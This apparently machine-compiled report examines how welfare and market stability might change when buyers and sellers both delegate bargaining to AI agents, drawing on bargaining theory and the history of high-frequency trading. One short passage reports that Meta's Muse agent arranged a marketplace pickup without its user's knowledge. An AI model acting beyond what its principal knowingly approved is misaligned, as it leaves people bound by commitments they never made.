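# What happens to welfare and stability when every party delegates bargaining to AI

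## What does it mean when both sides let AI bargain for them?

In delegated bargaining, AI systems negotiate the terms of a sale for the buyer and the seller. Companies have used software to set prices and place orders for decades, but it mostly followed fixed rules and acted for only one side of a deal. AI systems built on language models can search for goods, exchange messages, and make counter-offers, so a buyer and a seller could each delegate a whole negotiation. If most deals worked this way, people might save time and money, or they might lose money to whoever had the better AI system. Markets might also become more or less stable. The longest record of machines dealing with each other comes from financial exchanges, where computers took over most of the trading between about 2000 and 2012.

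For example, the owner of a used bicycle might accept as little as $300 for it, and a buyer might pay up to $400. The owner's AI system lists the bicycle at $420. The buyer's AI system finds the listing and offers $280, and after several messages the two systems settle on $340.

The two systems are *agents*, meaning AI systems that search, negotiate, or buy and sell on someone's behalf. The people they act for are their *principals*. A *reservation price* is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept, here $400 and $300. The *surplus* is the gain from the deal, which is the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's, or $100. At a price of $340, the buyer keeps $60 of the surplus and the seller keeps $40. At $390, the buyer would keep only $10, but the surplus would still be $100.

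AI agents bargain with incomplete information and within limits their principals set. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a buyer's agent and a seller's agent in this position. The buyer may set a spending cap or a minimum gain, and the seller may restrict discounts or forbid the use of certain data. In the model, two agents with the same idea of fairness can still fail to trade. Suppose both principals ask for an even split of the gains, and both agents know the seller would accept as little as $300. The seller's agent guesses from browsing records that the buyer would pay up to $460, so it holds out for $380. The buyer's agent knows the true limit is $400 and won't go above $350. They make no deal, and the $100 gain from trade is lost.

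### How far delegation had come by December 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several large AI companies released agents that can shop. Meta launched Muse in the United States and Canada in September, and later that month it ranked first in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. By late October people had downloaded it more than ten million times, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). OpenAI also launched its own always-on agents, Dots, in September. It opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, according to its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Anthropic released a preview of a similar agent, Claude Duet, in October.

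These agents seldom spend money unsupervised. Dots can pay through a digital wallet that OpenAI introduced in November for some US subscribers, but the user reviews the items and total, then approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, also reports that OpenAI intends to give the agents more control over time. Walmart already lets customers choose between approving every order and letting an agent buy alone up to a cap of, for example, $50, $100 or $200.

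Retailers disagree about whether to let outside agents in. Amazon blocked Muse in September, while Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, welcomed it. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) attributes the split partly to advertising, which depends on human visitors. Others fall in between. The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, but the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools and keeps agents away from its own checkout, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The law is also unsettled. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon's site, and won a court order. A federal appeals court lifted the order in August 2026 because it found that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Manchon (2026) recounts the case,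 which is ongoing, in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*.

Despite the many downloads, agents make very few purchases. More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150, or 0.016% (Manic 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). Ndidi Oteh, head of the consultancy Accenture Song, put the agents' share of US Black Friday and Cyber Monday purchases at less than 1%, and thought it could reach 10% in 2027 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Faster-growing figures tend to measure something other than purchases by agents. AI traffic to US retail sites rose 91% in a year (Adobe 2026, *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online*), but most of the visitors who bought something presumably did so themselves. One obstacle is that most consumers do not trust AI enough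 to let it spend their money (Sataua 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*).

These agents buy most things at posted prices, which they either pay or reject to look elsewhere. An agent that compares forty shops can still put pressure on prices, but it doesn't bargain with anyone on the seller's side. OpenAI's own examples are similar. A Dot may notice that a television its user bought weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's published price-match policy and, once the user agrees, request a refund under that policy.

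AI bargaining is furthest along in procurement, where firms buy from their suppliers. Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale to reach binding contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). These firms have automated their own side of the negotiation, but the supplier may well still be a person. Business purchases suit the technology because their prices are usually negotiable. The futurologist Magnus Lindkvist expects agents to take over such haggling on both sides, but in September he saw only "a mild interest" among companies, according to Business Leader's *Agentic commerce*.

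Among private individuals, deals with an AI agent on each side remain rare outside experiments such as Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents traded real goods for people. Early use of agents has led to some mishaps. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026), drawing on The Guardian's reporting, describes a Toronto man who had switched on a setting that let Muse answer messages about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. The agent arranged a pickup without his knowledge, and the buyer waited about twenty minutes and left with nothing. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it sends its agents to haggle with other agents over things like a second-hand bicycle.

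### Welfare and stability

Welfare here includes both the total surplus from all deals and how people divide it. The total grows when agents find gains that their principals would never have had time to look for. It shrinks when agents fail to agree on a deal that would have benefited both sides, or when they trade something that is worth less to the buyer than to the seller. For example, if a bicycle is worth $400 to a buyer and $410 to its owner, but the buyer's agent overestimates how much the buyer likes it and pays $430, the sale destroys $10 of surplus. Whatever the two sides spend on bargaining also reduces the total.

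Customers as a group can end up with less of the surplus even when most of them pay less. Xie cites a field experiment in which the economists Dubé and Misra estimated the effect of setting a personal price for each customer, compared with the best single price for all. The seller's expected profit rose by 19%. More than 60% of customers got a lower price, but the customers' combined share of the surplus fell by 23% because the rest lost more than the majority gained.

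A market is stable when prices and supply don't change suddenly for reasons unrelated to value. A fall in bicycle prices after a new factory opens is normal, but the market would be unstable if thousands of sellers' agents misread the same message and withdrew their listings within a minute. LaMontagne's MIT overview, *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, lists this risk among the obstacles to agent shopping, because one faulty instruction can set off a cascade when many agents connect to each other. Share prices have already behaved this way, most famously in the US flash crash of May 2010.

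### How an exchange works

Traders on an exchange do not haggle. They post offers to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price, and the exchange keeps a public list of the offers that nobody has yet accepted. This list is the *order book*. For one company's shares it might look like this:

| Standing offers to buy | Standing offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 400 shares at $19.99 | 300 shares at $20.01 |
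| 300 shares at $19.98 | 200 shares at $20.02 |
| 600 shares at $19.97 | 500 shares at $20.03 |

The *bid-ask spread* is the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, here two cents. *Depth* is the quantity on offer at or near the best price. A buyer who wants 100 shares pays $20.01 each, but one who wants 600 must take all 300 at $20.01, all 200 at $20.02 and another 100 at $20.03, which leaves the cheapest remaining offer two cents higher. *Liquidity* is how cheaply and quickly one can trade a given quantity without moving the price like this. A market with a narrow spread and a deep book is liquid.

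Many of the standing offers come from *market makers*, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker who buys at $19.99 and sells at $20.01 earns the two-cent difference. But bad news may arrive, and someone may sell to the market maker at the old price before it can withdraw its offer to buy. Fast reactions are therefore valuable, and many market makers now use *high-frequency trading* (HFT), automated trading that profits from reacting within milliseconds or less.

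Exchanges come closer than any other market to a world in which every party delegates. Automated traders came to act for both buyers and sellers, faster than their owners could supervise them. Because exchanges record every order, economists could measure how costs, profits and stability changed. Regulators have also had years to try out remedies.

### High-frequency negotiation

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that high-frequency trading (HFT) may get a counterpart in *high-frequency negotiation*, in which AI agents bargain at a speed and volume no person could follow. Preliminary studies suggest that when AI assistants negotiate with each other, the more capable ones win better deals for their users. Each user then has a reason to want a stronger agent with more computing power, and Tomašev and colleagues find it plausible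 that people would also want it to negotiate at ever higher frequency. They suggest that high-frequency negotiation may become as important to future societies as HFT is today.

The paper accepts that the extra computing power could be worthwhile, since it goes into working out what people want and reconciling their wishes, but warns that more deals give small advantages more chances to add up. An agent that gets two dollars more per deal hardly matters to someone who haggles three times a year, but it would matter over several thousand deals. One remedy the paper suggests, based on an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is to give every user the same amount of a special currency that their agents can use to bid for shared resources. The paper concedes that a more capable agent might still bid better with the same amount, and that people without agents would need some other protection.

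The analogy with high-frequency trading (HFT) is loose. On an exchange, the first trader to reach an offer gets it, so a fraction of a millisecond can be worth money. A buyer's agent that answers a bicycle's owner in a millisecond instead of a minute gains nothing unless someone else wants the same bicycle. In a market like that, agents mostly add volume, because one agent can question hundreds of sellers at once and keep every conversation going for days.

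The harm that a failure among agents could do depends on what Tomašev and colleagues call *permeability*, or how much the agents' markets and the human economy affect each other. A crash costs users nothing if their agents trade play money in a sealed test environment, but it affects everyone if the agents spend from ordinary bank accounts on ordinary goods. Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to arise by accident unless people design something else. Today's shopping agents fit that forecast because they spend their users' own money. A separate currency for agents could provide some insulation, though Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless. They also point out that no single company or government controls permeability, because it results from what a great many people allow their agents to do.

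For now, human approval provides much of the protection against agents' mistakes. A user who checks each purchase can stop a mistake before it costs anything. Users could not check every decision in high-frequency negotiation, where agents could make thousands in an instant.

### Exchanges and negotiated purchases compared

Lessons from finance carry over only as far as the two kinds of market are alike, and they differ in at least five ways.

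| | Exchange | Negotiated purchase | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Identical: one share of a company is as good as another | Varied: condition, delivery, warranty and seller all differ | Where goods vary, agents must judge quality as well as price |
| Prices | Public: traders see standing offers and recent sales | Private: often only the two sides know the price | Buyers cannot easily tell whether they overpaid |
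| Venue | Central: trades pass through venues with common rules | None: deals happen in shops, on websites and in private messages | Without a venue, nobody can pause trading or enforce one set of rules |
| Participants | Vetted members, who answer for the orders they send | Anyone with an agent | A cheat can come back under another name |
| Resale and borrowing | Traders resell within seconds, often with borrowed money | Most buyers keep the goods and pay with their own money | Falling prices can force indebted traders to sell, which lowers prices further |

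When prices are private, identical goods can keep selling at different prices. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, two US non-profit groups, published a test in which 437 volunteers shopped for the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one supermarket in Washington, D.C., the volunteers saw four different prices for a dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79. Instacart said that its price tests were limited and random, and it stopped them within two weeks, as Manchon reports. On an exchange, traders would close such a gap almost at once by buying at $3.99 and reselling at $4.79. Instacart shoppers cannot do this because they don't see each other's prices and can't easily resell eggs.

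The distinction between admitting vetted members and admitting anyone is starting to blur. Home Depot says it will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). LaMontagne describes the Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard under which an agent carries digitally signed statements of what its principal allows it to do, which the principal can revoke. A shop could use these statements to check an agent's authority, but not whether the principal is honest.

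Some purchases are also more like exchange trades than the bicycle purchase is. A metals wholesaler buys standard-grade copper, often on credit, and resells it. Its prices may be private and its suppliers scattered, but a sudden fall in the price of copper could push it to sell its stock quickly, much as it would push a trader who had borrowed money.

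## What can cheap bargaining fix, and what can it not?

The main economic argument for letting agents bargain is that bargaining takes time and effort. Suppose a student would pay up to $12 for a desk lamp, and its owner would accept as little as $4. A sale would create $8 of surplus. But if each has to spend half an hour messaging to settle on a price, they may well not bother. Economists call such effort a *transaction cost*. The term also covers finding a trading partner, writing a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it.

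The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that transaction costs explain why firms exist. A company could hire a new contractor for every task, but it would have to find each one, haggle over the price and check the work, so it employs people instead. In 1960 he considered what would happen if bargaining were free. If a rancher's cattle trampled a neighbour's crops, the two would agree to put up a fence whenever it cost less than the damage. Liability law would affect who paid for the fence, but not whether they built it.

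### Deals that become worth making

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply Coase's argument to AI agents. They expect agents to take over work that people now do themselves or pay brokers to do, but think the larger effect may come from tasks nobody would otherwise attempt. If a sink leaks, an agent could diagnose the fault, find the parts, choose a plumber and book the visit. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* gives the examples of comparing insurance policies and negotiating a lease.

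Agents could also change how long bargaining lasts. Many buyers accept a mediocre price because they are tired of negotiating. An agent is limited by computing power rather than time, so Shahidi and colleagues expect it to start earlier and hold out longer. Their example is an agent that begins negotiating in January 2026 for a summer rental in 2027.

Inexperienced buyers might gain the most. Someone who buys a home once a decade deals with people who sell homes every day, and an AI agent could make up for that inexperience by drawing on millions of past transactions. But sellers may find it easier to delegate. A seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer also cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and much else that is hard to put into instructions.

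Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems. Messages that take no effort to send can swamp the people who receive them, as job applications already do. Firms may make their prices harder to compare to frustrate agents. Large price differences remain, although many economists once predicted that the internet would end them by making comparison easy. Agents could even widen these differences. If every buyer's agent finds the product that fits its user best, rival products become poorer substitutes and sellers have less reason to cut prices. A buyer's agent that reveals its user's tastes may get a better match, but it may also help the seller work out how much the user would pay.

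For these reasons, Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. In an earlier draft, from September 2025, they point out that using an agent could be worthwhile for each person and still leave everyone with a poor result. Some transaction costs will also remain. Someone still has to collect the lamp, and if the trip takes more than $8 worth of their time, the sale isn't worth making, however little the bargaining costs.

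### Why worthwhile deals still fail

Making bargaining free doesn't reveal what the other side would accept. A buyer who would pay $400 has a reason to act as if the limit were $350, and so does an agent acting for that buyer. Sometimes both sides hold out for too much and lose a deal that would have benefited them both. This can happen even if neither agent guesses wrong, unlike the failed bicycle sale in Xie's model.

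*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale every time a buyer values an item more than its seller does. The result holds when each side knows its own reservation price but has only a rough idea of the other's, either side can refuse to take part, and no outsider contributes money. It covers sealed bids, single offers and long exchanges of messages. The proof assumes that the possible ranges of the two reservation prices overlap, so neither side can be sure that any gain exists. It also assumes that the two prices are independent, that every price within each range is possible, and that both sides care only about their average gain.

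A buyer who could profit by understating the most they would pay will tell the truth only if the procedure leaves them at least as much profit for doing so. The same is true of a seller who could profit by overstating the least they would accept. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that if every worthwhile sale is to go ahead, the profits needed to keep both sides honest add up to more than the sales create.

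In the standard example, the buyer's reservation price *v* and the seller's reservation price *c* are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $100. The buyer values the item more than the seller does in half of all encounters. If all of those encounters led to a sale, the average surplus across all encounters, including those without a sale, would be 1/6, or $16.67.

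The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a simple way to bargain in this setting. Each side writes down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two, and otherwise they don't trade. The best-known *equilibrium*, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, is

- the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12
- the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4

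The buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's asking price only when *v* − *c*, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, is at least 1/4, or $25. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $80 and the seller would accept as little as $50. The buyer offers $61.67, the seller asks $58.33, and they trade at $60. If the buyer would pay only up to $70, the buyer offers $55, below the $58.33 asking price, so they don't trade and miss out on a gain of $20.

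Crawford (2015) reports the size of this loss in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*. The chance of a sale falls from 50% to 9/32, or about 28%. The average surplus falls from 1/6 to 9/64, about 84% of what was possible. Surplus falls proportionally less than sales because the deals that fail are those that would have produced the smallest gains.

No procedure can do better in this example than Chatterjee and Samuelson's. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the average gap between the two reservation prices, among completed sales, must be at least 1/2. The average would be only 1/3 if every worthwhile sale went ahead. Chatterjee and Samuelson's procedure raises it to exactly 1/2 by dropping the sales with a gap below 1/4.

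An outsider could make the remaining sales happen by charging the buyer only *c* and paying the seller *v*, because neither side could then improve its own price by lying. But the outsider would lose *v* − *c* on every sale. That loss averages 1/6 per encounter, which equals the entire gain from trade.

Better agents do not remove this loss as long as reservation prices stay private and each agent bargains for its own side. The 84% figure is already for two bargainers who calculate perfectly. The table compares it with other ways of trading in the same example. The posted-price figures are for a seller who sets the most profitable price and refuses to haggle.

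| Way of trading | Chance of a sale | Average surplus | Share of the possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale goes ahead | 50% | $16.67 | 100% |
| Best possible bargaining | 28% | $14.06 | 84% |
| Seller posts a price | 25% | $12.50 | 75% |
| Both sides bargain too hard | 12.5% | $8.33 | 50% |
| Broker seeks the highest profit | 12.5% | $8.33 | 50% |

In this example, perfect haggling adds only about $1.56 per encounter to what a price tag achieves, and clumsy haggling does worse than the price tag. The row for bargaining too hard comes from Crawford's analysis of people who exaggerate but don't expect the other side to do the same. They trade only when the gap is at least $50. Crawford gives the surplus as 1/24, or $4.17, but that is each side's gain, so the total is $8.33.

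The two sides can trade only through the broker in the last row. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that such a broker also earns the most by allowing only sales with a gap of at least $50. The $8.33 includes the broker's profit. A company that supplied both agents and charged for each deal could have a similar reason to restrict trade.

The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's reservation price can only be $1 or $4, and the buyer's can only be $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile sale. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that people value each extra dollar equally however much money they have. In a later version, they find that two parties can trade efficiently under realistic levels of risk aversion, despite knowing little about each other. This is more likely to matter for a house than for a $12 lamp, since buying the lamp hardly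 changes anyone's wealth.

Competition helps too. If twenty people nearby are selling similar bicycles, an owner who exaggerates risks losing the buyer to one of the others. An agent can easily find all twenty, so easier search can reduce a loss that easier haggling cannot. But a buyer of unusual goods, or a firm that can't readily replace its supplier, may have no one else to turn to.

### What happens when offers take almost no time

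Faster bargaining might seem to solve the problem of delay, if not secrecy. In the standard model of delay, published by Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, neither party has private information. Two people take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of known size. Whoever rejects an offer makes the next one, and each round of waiting reduces the value of a deal to a fraction δ of what it was in the round before.

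Suppose the person making an offer keeps a share *x* and offers the other person 1 − *x*. The other person could refuse, make the next offer and get *x* one round later, which is worth δ*x* now. They will therefore accept no less than δ*x*, so the first person offers exactly that. Setting 1 − *x* = δ*x* gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ). With a surplus of $100 and δ = 0.9, the first person keeps $52.63 and the other accepts $47.37 at once.

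When offers take almost no time, δ approaches 1, the split approaches 50–50, and the advantage of going first disappears. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, the result approaches the *Nash bargaining solution*, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. A slight change in the rules can give the advantage to the responder instead. In the model in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both sides can visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost, and the responder gets the larger part. That advantage also disappears as δ approaches 1.

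Differences in patience still matter however fast the agents bargain. If waiting costs the seller twice as much per day as it costs the buyer, the buyer gets about two thirds of the surplus even when the agents exchange offers every millisecond. An owner who needs rent money by Friday is in a weak position with or without an agent.

When offers are exchanged very quickly, Rubinstein's bargaining model may no longer predict how the money will be split. In the model, an unequal split fails because the side with less can demand slightly more, and the other side would rather agree than wait. *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit* (van Damme, Selten and Winter, 1989) adds the condition that offers must be in whole cents. If waiting one round costs less than a cent, the other side would rather wait than give up a cent, so any split can be an equilibrium. At an interest rate of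 10% a year, waiting one round costs less than a cent for sums up to about $52,576 if an offer takes a minute, and up to about $3.2 million if it takes a second.

Long delays can also be equilibria, because each side may expect to lose everything if it deviates. Van Damme and colleagues doubted that such tiny amounts would influence real bargainers. Even so, their result means that impatience alone doesn't determine who gets what when fast agents bargain. Instructions from principals or habits learned in training could determine it instead.

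Delay can also persist if some agents are stubborn, meaning they have instructions never to concede. When each side suspects that the other's agent is stubborn, even a flexible agent has a reason to hold out so that it seems stubborn too. In these models, delay persists even as offers speed up and disappears only as stubborn agents become rare.

AI agents take more rounds to reach a deal than the theory predicts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which one agent bought supplies from another. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of them, after an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium benchmark. The high rate of agreement doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because only the buyer had private information. The extra rounds would matter little if each took a few seconds, but they would matter much more if a manager had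 to approve every round.

Liang and Xu also point out that delegation separates a principal's actual patience from the patience its agent shows in bargaining. A principal can tell the agent to bargain as if waiting were more or less harmful than it really is. For example, an owner who needs rent money by Friday can send an agent that bargains as if the owner could wait all year.

### Sending a tougher agent

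Thomas Schelling described the advantage of such an agent in the 1950s. A negotiator who can't give way may get a better deal than one who is free to compromise, provided the other side knows this. Someone who would probably give in can therefore gain by sending a representative with fixed orders. Economists call this *strategic delegation*.

Suppose the bicycle's owner would accept as little as $300 and the buyer would pay up to $400. The buyer's agent has orders never to go above $310 and can prove it. The owner is better off accepting $310 than keeping the bicycle, so the buyer gets $90 of the $100 surplus. But the owner can also send an agent that provably won't go below $390. If both do this, there is no sale and they lose the whole $100.

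In this example, the best reply to a rigid agent is to concede, so each principal wants to commit first. Rasmusen models a milder version in which each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher makes a breakdown more likely. The two sides end up with equal shares because whoever expects a larger share also loses more if talks break down, but some negotiations still fail.

Principals can also make an agent tougher by lying to it. Return to the example in which each reservation price lies anywhere between $0 and $100, and suppose both agents are completely honest. They compare the limits they have received and trade halfway between them whenever the buyer's limit is higher. Each principal must decide whether to give the agent a true limit. A buyer who lies reports two thirds of the true figure. A seller who lies reports a figure one third of the way from the true one up to $100. The average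 gains per encounter are:

| | Seller tells the truth | Seller lies |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer tells the truth | $8.33 each | Buyer $3.70, seller $11.11 |
| Buyer lies | Buyer $11.11, seller $3.70 | $4.17 each |

Each side gains more by lying, whatever the other does. Yet when both lie, each gets half of what they would have gained if both had been honest. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If the buyer would pay $80 and the seller would accept $50, their lies change these limits to $53.33 and $66.67, and their honest agents correctly report that no deal is possible within those limits. Races for speed on exchanges have a similar structure.

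Principals who foresee each other's lies will lie somewhat less. If they adjust their claims until neither can gain by changing, they can arrive at Chatterjee and Samuelson's formulas and get $7.03 each. Using honest agents therefore leads to the same 84% of the possible gains, because the principals now exaggerate as the bargainers did before.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, found the same temptation to misreport when agents learn from experience. In one of their examples, two competing firms each tell an agent their production cost, and the agents then repeatedly choose how much to produce. With truthful reports, each firm earns 1/36. A firm that alone understates its cost earns 1/32, because its agent produces more and the rival's agent learns to produce less. If both firms understate their costs to the point where neither gains by changing its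 report, each earns only 1/50. Unlike a failed bicycle sale, this outcome benefits someone, because customers pay a tenth less.

Lying to one's own agent is sometimes harmless. In games similar to matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, Kolumbus and Nisan found that both principals lie but end up with what honesty would have given them. In some other games, the lies even leave both better off. Crawford and Hal Varian found a harmless case in 1979. When two people divide a sum of money by Nash's formula, each does best to claim not to fear risk, and if both do, they split the money equally. Lies do the most harm when they can prevent a deal.

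Some evidence also suggests that delegation makes people fairer. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made fairer choices in bargaining games when they acted through an agent they had programmed. A fixed plan commits people in advance and leaves them less room to react angrily to the other side's last move. But a firm that adjusts its agent after every thousand deals may have different motives from someone writing a plan for a one-off game. In experiments with AI agents, tough instructions have sometimes won better terms but led to fewer deals.

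### Would provable instructions or shared data help?

Agents could have an advantage over human negotiators if they could prove what their instructions are. Kolumbus and Nisan mention research on *program equilibrium*, in which each agent can read the other's commitments before acting. A buyer's agent could follow the rule "split the surplus evenly if your agent has this same rule, and otherwise refuse to go above $310". The owner would then have reason to adopt the same rule. Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai similarly showed in 1991 that principals may be able to sustain cooperation by giving their agents contracts that everyone can see.

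*Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) analyses a single intermediary that all the players authorise to act for them. In a prisoner's dilemma, this intermediary can sustain an outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection. The same arrangement could help sellers coordinate against their customers.

These methods work when the problem is how the agents will behave, but they don't reveal how much a principal really wants the bicycle. A buyer's agent can prove that it was told to pay at most $310, but it can't prove that the buyer would refuse to pay $311. Even if both agents provably followed the same perfectly fair rules, they would still split the surplus according to the limits their principals gave them, as in the table above.

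Secure data sharing has the same weakness. Two agents could enter their limits into a sealed program that announces only a price or "no deal". This would keep a seller from seeing a buyer's high limit and exploiting it. But both sides would still have an incentive to lie, because their reports affect the price in the same way whether or not anyone else sees them. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof already allows for a coordinator who receives both reports in confidence.

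Sealed exchanges are more useful for facts that one side can check. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who wants to know about maternity leave but fears that asking will count against her. Both sides could commit their agents in advance to ask every lawful question without penalty and pass on only the relevant answers. This works because the employer has a leave policy that it can state truthfully and will later have to follow.

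Some of what goes into a reservation price can also be checked. A bicycle's owner could show a dealer's written offer of $300, and a wholesaler could share its invoices. Owners with high offers would want to show them, so a buyer's agent might reasonably suspect that an owner who shows nothing has a low one. As more evidence becomes available, less remains private and fewer deals should fail. But no document records how much someone likes a bicycle. A buyer who reveals more than the seller does may also pay more. Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that the owners wouldn't raise their prices.

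Another solution is to commit to a trading procedure early. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe an earlier procedure, designed by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, that makes every worthwhile sale happen, gives both sides a reason to be honest and needs no subsidy. A person who already knows their reservation price may expect to lose by taking part, but people who signed up before they knew what they would want to buy or sell could still expect to gain on average. This arrangement would suit agents that handle hundreds of small deals a year, though their principals would have to give up the right to withdraw from any deal that looked bad for them.

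## Did automation make trading cheaper for ordinary investors?

The bid-ask spread is part of what investors pay to trade shares. Economists usually count half of it as the cost of one trade, so a two-cent spread costs an investor one cent per share. They express this cost in *basis points*, or hundredths of a percent. One cent on a $20 share is 5 basis points, or $5 on a $10,000 order.

Spreads, commissions and fees fell as trading became electronic, although costs also became more erratic, according to *Electronic trading and market structure*, a review published by the UK government. The timing alone doesn't show that automation was the cause. In early 2001, US exchanges cut the smallest allowed price step to one cent, which made narrower spreads possible with or without automation. Spreads also widened when share prices dropped in 2001 and 2002, so some of the later narrowing may have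 been a recovery from that.

Automation could have made trading more expensive. If traders had mostly used fast computers to exploit out-of-date offers, market makers would have needed wider spreads to cover their losses.

### New York's switch to automatic quotes

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used a change at the New York Stock Exchange to test for cause and effect. Until 2003, clerks on the exchange floor typed in each stock's best prices by hand and could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced "autoquote", software that published new prices whenever the order book changed, so trading programs could spot an unusually wide spread at once and post a better price. Electronic messages about the most active fifth of stocks rose by about 50%, far more than faster typing could explain.

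The exchange switched six large stocks to autoquote on January 29, 2003, more than 200 others over the next two months, and the rest on May 27. Between those dates, some stocks had autoquote and others did not. Share prices rose that spring, but this affected both groups. If spreads narrowed by 3 basis points in the stocks that had switched and by 2 in those that had not, autoquote would account for the difference of 1. Hendershott and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 1,082 stocks. They also compared each stock with its own past, so that lasting differences between companies wouldn't distort the result.

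The exchange started with large, active stocks, and among those it mainly picked ones whose *specialist*, the trader in charge of the stock on the exchange floor, was open to new technology. This nonrandom order would bias the comparison only if spreads in those stocks were about to narrow for some other reason. That seems unlikely, since the exchange set the order in late 2002 and the early stocks stood out only in size and trading activity.

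For the largest fifth of companies, autoquote narrowed the half-spread between posted offers by 0.50 basis points. The effective half-spread, which is based on actual trade prices, narrowed by 0.17 basis points for these companies and by 0.21 and 0.23 for the next two fifths. For the largest companies, the effective half-spread averaged 3.67 basis points between 2001 and 2005, so autoquote cut the cost of trading their shares by about 5%, or 17 cents on a $10,000 order. That saving came from one change over a few months, and automation as a whole may have saved investors much more.

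The smallest two fifths of companies showed no reliable change. Most of their stocks switched on the last day, which left few stocks that had not yet switched to compare them with. Few algorithms may have traded these stocks in 2003, too.

Market makers also offered slightly less at each price. For the largest companies, an increase in algorithmic trading that narrowed the quoted spread by 10% reduced the amount on offer by about 4%, from an average of roughly $92,000. Someone buying $10,000 of shares wouldn't notice. A pension fund might have to buy the last 4% of its order at a worse price, but it would still save money overall unless the spread on that part were more than 240% wider than before.

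### Who kept the savings

Market makers kept most of the savings at first. Suppose one sells a share for a cent more than the midpoint between the best offers. If the midpoint rises by 0.6 cents over the next five minutes, the market maker loses 0.6 cents of that gain and keeps 0.4. Algorithms reduced such losses because they could withdraw an out-of-date offer before someone accepted it. For the largest companies, Hendershott and colleagues estimated that a given increase in algorithmic trading cut these losses by 0.53 basis points. Market makers kept 0.35 of that, and investors got the other 0.18, or about a third. The split was similar for the next-largest fifth of companies.

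This surprised Hendershott and colleagues, who had expected competition to reduce market makers' revenue. They suggested that few firms had good algorithms in 2003, since these take a long time to build and test. The specialists' share of trading in the largest stocks fell, so the gains probably went to newer firms. Similarly, if only a few companies can supply good bargaining agents, they could charge enough to keep much of the savings until competitors catch up.

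### A fast market maker in Dutch shares

The exchange Chi-X began competing with Euronext for trading in Dutch shares in April 2007, but attracted only 1–2% of trades in its first months. In August, one high-frequency trader started trading on both exchanges, and Chi-X's share jumped above 10%. *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers* (Menkveld, 2010) found that spreads on Dutch shares fell by about half compared with those on Belgian shares. The Belgian shares also traded on Euronext, but Chi-X didn't add them until a year later.

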